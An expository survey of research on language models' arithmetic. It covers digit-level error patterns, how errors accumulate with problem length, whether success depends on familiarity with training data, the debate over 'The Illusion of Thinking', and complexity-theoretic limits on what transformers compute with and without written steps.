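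When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5's errors followed a clear pattern. The model did well when the answer had as many digits as the longer number, but its accuracy fell to 8.25 per cent on the 400 problems where the answer had an extra digit. In 365 of those, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

Their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, suggests why. The first groups are 830 and 352, which add up to 1183 with the carry, but the first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118. Because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, its fourth digit, 3, is pushed into the second token, 315, whose other two digits come from the next pair of groups. With commas, the groups line up, because 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536.

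GPT-3.5's accuracy was not clearly related to the number of carries in a sum. Nearly all its remaining errors were off by one, usually in the last digit of a token, the digit that depends on a carry from the next group.

Singh and Strouse argue that such regular errors point to an underlying algorithm and count against "fuzzy" matching to similar training problems. This is a good argument against matching, because matching whole sums would not concentrate errors in the fourth digit. But regular errors could also come from several partial methods that share a weakness, and error patterns alone can't distinguish that from a single algorithm.

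### Wrong digits in multiplication

In multiplication, the last digit of the answer should be the easiest to get right, because it depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. In 592 × 392 = 232,064, the final 4 comes from 2 × 2. The first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, the square of 31622776601683793319 begins with 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with 1.

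But in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found the opposite pattern in two sizes of Llama 2 and in Mistral-7B, all answering directly. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured the probability it assigned to the correct digit. On 592 × 392, both Llama models confidently gave the correct first digit, 2, but gave the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20 per cent of samples.

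Rounding could explain the success with first digits. The rounded product 600 × 400 is 240,000, which also begins with 2, and few products are as sensitive to rounding as those two squares. The failure on the last digit is stranger. It became less severe when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, although those digits don't affect the last one. On products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral-7B.

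Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model may continue differently when its internal state reflects an earlier mistake. On 592 × 392, the most common output in place of the sixth digit was the marker that ends the answer. Both Llama models often stopped after five digits, so part of the explanation may simply be that they failed to track how long the answer should be. The averages come from only ten problems at each combination of lengths.

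In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked at multiplication in newer small models, using 16,991 problems that ranged from single-digit products to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Wen and colleagues' noise formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's products of two two-digit numbers worse than a flat line did. Multiplication produces much larger carries than addition. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99, while it always stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers.

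The tens column showed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7 per cent of them were odd if the correct digit was odd and even if it was even. For 47 × 36 = 1692, the model would be much more likely to write 1672 than 1682. A random wrong digit would match in this way only 44.4 per cent of the time. The model's wrong answers were also close to the true product, off by 1.1 per cent on average.

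The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The last two got fewer than 30 per cent of the problems right, so they may have been too close to guessing for the pattern to appear. Even among the Qwen models, the pattern did not consistently strengthen with accuracy, as Qwen3.5-0.8B was right more often than Qwen3.5-2B but showed the pattern less.

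Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (odd or even) more reliably than its exact value. This would fit the wave-like number representations that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), but Bolton's team studied only the model's answers, not its internals.

### How errors build up with length

Longer calculations give a model more chances to go wrong. If each risky step fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, a sum with 15 close carries would come out right about 74 per cent of the time.

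Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They left out answers with other kinds of error and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, the chance that its first mistake comes after i correct carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, so the errors were not fully independent.

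In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that errors on long repetitive tasks are linked because the same slightly wrong parameters process every token, so a digit that the model misreads early can disturb all later steps. In their account, small errors in attention add up as the text gets longer, and the answer goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold.

To turn this into a formula, they suppose that the error can point in q independent directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. In each direction, the size of the error follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the length c. The answer is correct if the overall error stays below the threshold. This gives an accuracy of

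a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which is the same integral stopped at a finite point. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is about 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. The table compares these values with those for independent errors, with p chosen so that the two laws agree at length 100.

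| Length | Independent errors | Threshold formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Under the threshold formula, a model can look almost perfect on short problems, but its accuracy can then fall quickly as the problems get longer. A user who tested it only at length 50 would have little warning of the drop in accuracy at length 200.

At very long lengths, the accuracy falls in proportion to 1/c^q. This is because x = q/(2rc²) becomes small as c grows, and for small x, γ(q/2, x) is close to x^(q/2) divided by q/2. For q = 2, 1 − exp(−x) is close to x, so the accuracy approaches 1/(rc²), and doubling the length divides it by about four. The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, which would divide the accuracy by 16 at each doubling when q = 2. That appears to be a slip, because the paper's appendix gives 1/c^q.

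Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. The eight tasks included reversing lists, adding binary numbers, multiplying by 7,869 and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula fitted most of the results well. They say the assumption that errors are independent fits badly, but they give no figures for that comparison.

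A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because r and q can take different values for each model and task. The data also do not establish how the errors accumulate. A version in which the error grows with the square root of the length, as it would if the errors were unrelated, fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the other version because its values of q were easier to interpret.

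The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that imposed one method. The model had to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and put the answer back together. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that the model would not use a method it had already learned. The formula fitted with this prompt, but the fitted q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

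If the errors come from attention to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication with a prompt that turns numbers into polynomials. To multiply 34 by 25, the model writes them as 4 + 3x and 5 + 2x, where the power of x marks each digit's place. The product is 20 + 23x + 6x². Carrying from left to right then gives the digits 0, 5 and 8, starting with the units, so the answer is 850.

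The polynomial prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the ordinary prompt. In the fitted curves for multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, Flash's accuracy falls to half at about 8 digits with the ordinary prompt and at about 17 with the polynomial prompt. Pro's falls to half at about 12 with the ordinary prompt. The polynomial prompt also includes instructions to write out more steps and check conversions carefully, so the labels may not explain all of the gain.

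## Whether success depends on resemblance to training examples

The addition method taught in school works the same way on 23 + 18 as on 24 + 18. Someone who has learned it should do equally well on both, even if one of the numbers appears in print far more often. A system that answers by resemblance to training examples should do better on the more familiar sum. Researchers can therefore look for pattern matching by checking whether accuracy changes with how familiar a problem is when the procedure stays the same.

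In the models of 2022 and 2023, success at arithmetic depended heavily on how closely a problem resembled training examples. The effect was much weaker in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The best models of 2026 multiply random numbers correctly so often that any remaining effect on multiplication must be small.

### Three meanings of "pattern matching"

A model could arrive at 47 × 36 = 1692 in at least three ways. It could have stored the whole product, as people store 7 × 8 = 56. It could have stored pieces, such as 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, and added them. Or it could follow a procedure that works for any two numbers but sometimes make mistakes in the steps. Only the first two involve resemblance to training examples, but all three can produce the same wrong answer, so they are easy to confuse.

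| Account | What accuracy should depend on | Result on a product that training never included |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored answers | How often the whole problem occurred | Failure |
| Reuse of stored sub-steps | How often the pieces occurred | Success if the pieces are common |
| General procedure, carried out unreliably | How many steps there are and how hard they are | Success on short problems, more errors on long ones |

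Recall of training examples cannot explain the best recent scores. The 9,000 four-digit numbers form about 40.5 million pairs to multiply, far more than ordinary text is likely to contain. In the test by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B got more than 98 per cent of a random sample right without written steps. Mohsenvand's test used pairs of 20-digit numbers. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ such pairs, which no training text could cover, and four models got all 20 problems right.

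The other two accounts are less clearly distinct. People doing long multiplication also combine stored pieces, the sums and products of single digits. A model that stored only those and combined them correctly for numbers of any length would be doing arithmetic in the ordinary sense. Reusing sub-steps becomes a weakness when the stored pieces are larger and more specific, because a new problem may need a piece the model lacks.

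### Common and rare numbers

EleutherAI, an open research group, published both its early language models and the text it had trained them on. This let Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, count how often each number occurred in that text. They then asked the models to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. For each task they measured a performance gap:

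Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9 per cent of multiplication problems right when the prompt contained two solved examples. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was common in the training text than when it was rare. On addition problems, it got 88.2 per cent right and the gap was 16.8 points. Adding more examples to the prompt, up to 16, hardly changed either gap. Even the rare numbers appeared in the training text on the order of millions of times.

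The team also ranked the multiplications by how often two of their numbers occurred within a few words of each other. The gap was 79.3 points when they ranked by the two factors and 89.9 points when they ranked by the first factor and the answer, such as 23 and 414 for 23 × 18. We would expect a larger gap with the answer included if the model were recalling answers.

But some of the gap may reflect difficulty, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. GPT-J-6B's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are almost the same size, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. This comparison isn't decisive, because 24 breaks into convenient factors and 23 doesn't.

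The gap between common and rare numbers almost disappeared in one task, converting decades to years. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B was nearly perfect on both. The conversion requires writing a zero after the number, and the model seems to have learned this rule.

### Common and rare rules

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, varied the rule instead of the numbers. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a number x and asked for the value of one of two formulas:

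f(x) = (9/5)x + 32

f(x) = (7/5)x + 31

The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the second has no particular use. GPT-4 got 33 per cent right with the temperature formula and none with the other. Because the same inputs give different answers in the two formulas, and some answers might be more probable as text than others, the team repeated the test with inputs chosen to make the answers match. GPT-4 then scored 44 per cent with the temperature formula and zero with the other, while GPT-3.5 scored 60 per cent and 1 per cent.

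Text for international readers often gives temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so recall of such pairs could explain some of GPT-4's success with the common conversion formula. Whatever method GPT-4 used, it did not work when 7 and 31 replaced 9 and 32. This is strong evidence that the model has no general procedure, at least for this kind of problem.

The same weakness appeared in tasks without arithmetic. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are among the most common online (Julius Caesar used three), while a shift of two is rare.

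In one sorting test, GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. As a control, it also sorted lists of numbers into ascending and descending order, which text mentions about equally often. It scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, so sorting backwards doesn't seem to be harder in itself.

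*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as in base 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 38 in base 9, you add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. The next column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 64, where base 10 would give 63.

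A model might fail simply because it overlooked the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked which number follows a given one, which has a different answer in base 9 if the number ends in 8. Arithmetic was one of 11 tasks that they changed in comparable ways. Accuracy was consistently and substantially lower on the changed versions, though still better than chance on most of them. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

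For addition, the result best fits the reuse of sub-steps. The carrying procedure is the same in both bases, but the facts about single digits differ, since 5 + 8 is 13 in base 10 and 14 in base 9. A stored "5 + 8 = 13" therefore hinders a model in base 9. It hinders people too, and even those who add fluently in base 10 need practice before they are reliable in another base. A lower score in base 9 doesn't show that a model lacks a procedure for carrying.

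### Sub-steps that occurred in training

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) most directly tests whether success depends on sub-steps that appeared in training. It represents each multiplication as a graph that leads from the digits through single-digit products, carries and partial products to the answer. The part of the graph for 47 × 36 that computes 47 × 6 = 282 also appears in the graph for 47 × 16, so a model trained on 47 × 16 has already been trained on that part.

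Without extra training, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59 per cent when multiplying two three-digit numbers to near zero on the largest problems, which used numbers of up to five digits. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems without written steps. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. Neither training on written steps nor a much longer run without them fixed this. The longer run was equivalent to 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000.

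Dziri and colleagues chose the fine-tuning problems, so they could count how often each part of a new calculation had appeared in them. Parts of calculations that ended in a right answer had appeared significantly more often than parts of those that ended in a wrong one. The model can't have produced this pattern by recalling whole answers, because the test problems weren't in the training set. This is the best evidence that the model reuses sub-steps, but it is a correlation, and the researchers say only that pattern matching "may be the cause".

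Their other findings are harder to interpret. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size left out of the training examples, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. They suggest that many of these products appeared in the model's original training text. But there are 810,000 such products, so ordinary text seems unlikely to account for most of the correct answers. The model may instead have computed part of the answer internally, without relying on its written working.

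Most of the faulty steps were correct calculations on a wrong number from an earlier step. The study interprets this as a sign that models memorise single steps and cannot combine them. A person who knows long multiplication but makes one early mistake would produce the same pattern of errors.

Dziri and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions such as independent errors, the chance of a right answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. The proof applies, as they point out, to any system that makes such errors, so it doesn't show whether a model is reusing stored pieces or following a general procedure unreliably.

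### Word problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the design to school word problems. One variation kept the story but changed the numbers. Another added an irrelevant clause, such as one giving the colour of the apples in a question about their price. Accuracy fell in both cases, but the reasons may have little in common. A model that has memorised a published problem will do worse when the numbers change. An irrelevant clause makes it harder to choose the right calculation, so the resulting errors are weak evidence about how a model adds or multiplies.

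*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys such results and distinguishes inability from performance that looks adequate but changes under minor variations. It calls the second kind a robustness issue. Most familiarity effects are robustness issues, because the model can do the task in one form but not in another.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats part of the same team's *Embers of Autoregression* study on o1-preview, the September 2024 version of o1. The repeated tests include the two formulas. o1-preview was about as accurate on the rare formula as on the common one, without the large gap found in GPT-4's results. It also wrote almost the same number of tokens for both, so the rare formula didn't seem to require extra work.

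o1-preview also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other tasks, but some of them may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model did substantially better on alphabetical order than on the reverse. On ciphers, a gap between common and rare shifts appeared when the hidden sentence was unlikely. The model also used far more tokens on acronyms made from second letters than on ordinary acronyms, even though it got at least 99.9 per cent right on both. The team did not try a harder version of the formulas, so a gap might return there too.

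Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. GPT-4's had ranged from 13 to 51 per cent, so the newer model was far more accurate, but the gap was no narrower. The same effect could apply to numbers, since some are much more common in text than others. In one example from the 2023 study, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

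These results come from a model that is now two years old. For newer models, scores on random products limit how large the effect could be. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of four-digit products right when answering directly. Even if every error fell on the least familiar tenth of the problems, it would still get 85 per cent of those right. The gap could therefore be at most about 15 points, compared with more than 70 for GPT-J-6B on much easier products. GPT-5.2 got only 33.2 per cent right, so its gap could be large. High scores on ordinary multiplication also don't establish how these models would do in base 9 or with an unfamiliar formula.

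### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Four of the six people who wrote *GSM-Symbolic* also worked on a study from Apple that set off a wider argument about reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

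2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places. River Crossing asks how a small boat can carry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent when their own is absent. Blocks World is about rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their limit of up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

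*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the study failed to separate reasoning from "typing". On this view, a model may be able to solve a puzzle but stop because the full list of moves is too long, so a fairer test would also accept other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. The reply also objects that the team did not check whether every puzzle had a solution.

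The objection about length is right for the largest towers. If a move takes ten tokens, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000. The prompt required the full list both in the working and in the answer, which would bring the total to about 82,000 tokens, more than the budget. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and by the same estimate, eight disks need only about 5,100 tokens for both lists.

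In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and reported where the first wrong move came. With eight disks it was typically around move 40, and with ten disks within about the first 100. Running out of space can't explain errors so early in the list.

The objection about impossible puzzles was also correct. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, so no answer could have been right. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The change barely affects the result, because most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

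Another suggested explanation was that software picks each token partly at random, which gives a long list many chances to go wrong. The team tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token. It then failed completely at eight disks, whereas with the usual random choice it solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine, so randomness had not caused the collapse.

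The most informative experiment gave the models the solution method. If they had failed because they didn't know the method, this should have helped. But accuracy did not improve on either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This suggests the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, which is a different problem from being unable to match the puzzle to something familiar.

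Shojaee and colleagues see a sign that familiarity matters when they compare two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. However, the three-pair version is the old jealous husbands puzzle with new characters, so it is not obscure. The two puzzles also require different skills, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by repeating a simple rule, while River Crossing requires checking who is left on each bank after every trip.

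In 2026, Raju and Netrapalli, who supplied the algorithm in some of their tests, suggested that models fail on longer problems because errors accumulate, rather than because reasoning collapses. Under their threshold formula with q = 2, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time over 31 moves has about a 4 per cent chance of being right over 255 moves, compared with 66 per cent if its errors were independent. A model's accuracy could therefore collapse sharply even if it were following a general procedure, but carrying out every step slightly wrongly.

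The size at which accuracy collapses also depends on the model. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums of thousand-digit numbers right. Each sum has about as many columns as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires moves, though a column requires less bookkeeping than a move.

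## What a transformer can compute in principle

When seven models failed to add up 30 small products, Patil and colleagues blamed a limit in the transformer's design that no larger model could overcome. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, can test that kind of claim. It shows that there is a limit to what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, but addition and multiplication are both within that limit, so it can't explain why models get them wrong.

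### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer processes all the positions in the text at once. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input adds more parallel work but no extra rounds of computation, so a method that needs a new round for every digit will run out of layers when the numbers are long enough.

Theorists study what a transformer can compute using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the size grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n³.

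In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC0 in a single forward pass. They assume that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has at most a constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough to store a position in the text but not the whole text. The usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and stacks these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is too.

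Addition looks as if it should need many rounds, because a carry can travel through every column. But a circuit can work out all the carries at once. Let gⱼ be true if the digits in column j add up to 10 or more, and pⱼ if they add up to exactly 9. Counting columns from the right, the carry into column i is

cᵢ = OR over all j < i of (gⱼ AND pⱼ₊₁ AND … AND pᵢ₋₁)

In 4738 + 5262, the units digits add up to 10 and the digits in every other column add up to 9, so the formula gives the leading 1 directly. The formula needs only AND, OR and NOT gates. This puts addition in AC0, which is a weaker class than TC0 because AC0 circuits have no threshold gates.

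Multiplication is harder because it involves counting. For example, 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. AC0 circuits can't count the ones in a long input, but threshold gates can, and both multiplication and division are in TC0. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved the division result in 2002. Their *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (2014) withdrew part of a corollary but kept the main theorem.

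A problem in TC0 may still need an unreasonably large transformer. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, show that a transformer of reasonable size is enough for basic arithmetic, under the same assumption about precision. They construct transformers that write the digits of the answer without intermediate steps. A fixed number of layers and a fixed width are enough to add any quantity of numbers of any length. Multiplication also takes a fixed number of layers, but the width grows with the square of the numbers' length.

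Patil and colleagues' task was a sum of this kind, because a model can store the single-digit products in a small table. The transformer design therefore does not rule out a correct answer.

### What one pass probably cannot do

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied expressions with arbitrarily deep brackets, using remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 7, 5 + 4 becomes 2, the remainder of 9, so ((5 + 4) × 3) − 6 becomes (2 × 3) − 6, which is 0. The numbers stay small, so any difficulty comes from the structure of the expression.

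They proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long expressions, even if its width grows polynomially with their length. The proof assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC0 differs even from P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

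The theorem doesn't establish how long an expression has to be before a given model fails, so it is compatible with GPT-5.5's near-perfect direct answers on short nested expressions in the test by Baherwani and colleagues.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, put numbers on a related kind of task, in which a system with a fixed number of possible states reads a string of symbols. An example is keeping track of five cups while someone shuffles them. A transformer doesn't have to follow the shuffles one by one. It can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Their construction for a string of n symbols needs

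4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle about 64 symbols and 80 layers about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. Either way, a large model has enough layers for very long inputs of this kind.

Some claims about what transformers can't compute are stronger than the proofs behind them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that transformers of any scale provably cannot compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones). The theorem it cites is about hard attention, in which each attention head considers only the highest-scoring position. Real models use softmax attention, which can average over many positions. Parity is in the complexity class TC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently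 Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that sufficiently wide transformers can compute everything in that class.

### How written steps change the limit

All these limits apply to a single forward pass, but a model that writes out its working uses many. The table shows the passes for 17 + 25 + 38 + 46, with the model writing a running total after each number.

| Pass | Total already in the text | Next number | Model writes |
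|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| 3 | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 46 | 126 |

The running total is stored in the text, not in the network's parameters, which are the same in all four passes. If the model writes 43 instead of 42 in the second pass and makes no other mistake, it will then write 81 and 127.

Four passes through an 80-layer model allow up to 320 layers of computation in sequence, because the last layer of one pass determines a token that the first layer of the next pass reads. This "effective depth", as Feng, Zhang and colleagues call it, grows with the length of the working. Adding four numbers doesn't need the extra depth, but evaluating deeply nested brackets probably does. The team proved that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out correct working for bracketed expressions of any length, again using remainders. At each step,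 the transformer does one operation and copies the rest of the expression.

How much computing power a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing t tokens.

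The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was in the same place and reads what it wrote there. If CoT(t) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with t written steps, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

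where TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) lists the same bounds as known results.

If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model still can't solve any problem outside TC0. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any system with a fixed number of states, however long the input. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

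Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² digit products, so it is well within P. But a polynomial number of steps can still be too many in practice. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers this way takes about a million digit products. Even at one token each, that is about 30 times the token budget in Mohsenvand's test.

The proofs also simplify the transformer slightly. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses attention that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the rest, and it modifies the step that rescales numbers between layers.

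### Numerical precision

So far the number of bits of precision could grow with the length of the input. If it stays constant, a single pass can only solve problems in AC0, which excludes multiplication. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out how large a fixed-depth transformer has to be in each case.

| Task | Bits grow with log n | Constant number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Constant size | Grows up to n² |
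| Adding many numbers | Constant size | Faster than any polynomial |
| Multiplying two numbers | Grows up to n² | Faster than any polynomial |

Every real model uses a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the right-hand column applies to all of them once the numbers are long enough. But Feng and colleagues count the 32-bit format float32 as growing precision, because the longest inputs are around 100,000 tokens and 32 is on the scale of the logarithm of that length. That is a reasonable approximation, but the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular format becomes inadequate.

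They also trained small transformers with three or five layers, using either float32 or the 16-bit format bfloat16, which can't store the number 257 exactly. Both versions stayed above 94 per cent accuracy when adding two numbers of up to 32 digits. In multiplication, the three-layer bfloat16 models became much less accurate at three digits and the five-layer ones at four digits, while the float32 models did better.

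Another experiment compressed Llama-3.1-8B, which normally runs in bfloat16, to 4 bits. Accuracy fell on every task, by nearly 20 per cent when adding three longer numbers. But it also fell when adding two numbers, which a low-precision model of reasonable size can do according to the theory, so compression may simply have damaged what the model had learned. The paper also treats bfloat16 as low precision in the first experiment and as the standard in the second. The experiments support the idea that precision matters for arithmetic, but they don't confirm the boundary in the theorem.

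Written steps can make up for low precision. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, provided it can write as many steps as it needs. The amount of text it can read at once has to grow with the memory the computation needs, whereas earlier proofs made it grow with the running time. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for softmax attention. In its constructions, the precision of the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, which is about 5 for a billion steps.

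*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that transformers with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, because of precision errors. Even with infinite precision, a change to one token has less and less effect as the text gets longer, so a model that must keep a minimum level of confidence in its output will fail on some problems. An agent with separate modules for memory and for carrying out steps doesn't have this limit.

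These papers make different assumptions, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. The dispute is also about inputs of unlimited length, while every sum a user types has a limited length. The 2026 paper accepts earlier results showing that transformers can reproduce Turing machines on inputs up to a fixed length.

### Whether training finds the right weights

The constructions show that suitable parameters, or weights, exist, but training still has to find them, and it can fail even on a trivial task. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) uses an artificial language in which each text is one randomly chosen symbol, repeated, so after the first symbol a model only has to copy. Weights chosen by hand can do this almost perfectly for any number of symbols. But when the researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of the language, learning became harder as they increased the number of symbols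 from 1,024 to 131,072. The paper attributes this to the model's output layer, which it describes as a bottleneck for the signal that training uses to correct the weights.

Sometimes training comes close to what the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects, then measured the longest sequence on which each model was still at least 95 per cent accurate. For the best model at each depth d, that length n approximately followed

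d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, compared with four in their construction. Extra width helped much less, because doubling it added only about seven shuffles. By the fitted curves, a model with 24 layers could follow about 310 shuffles, while one with six layers and twice the width could follow about 30.

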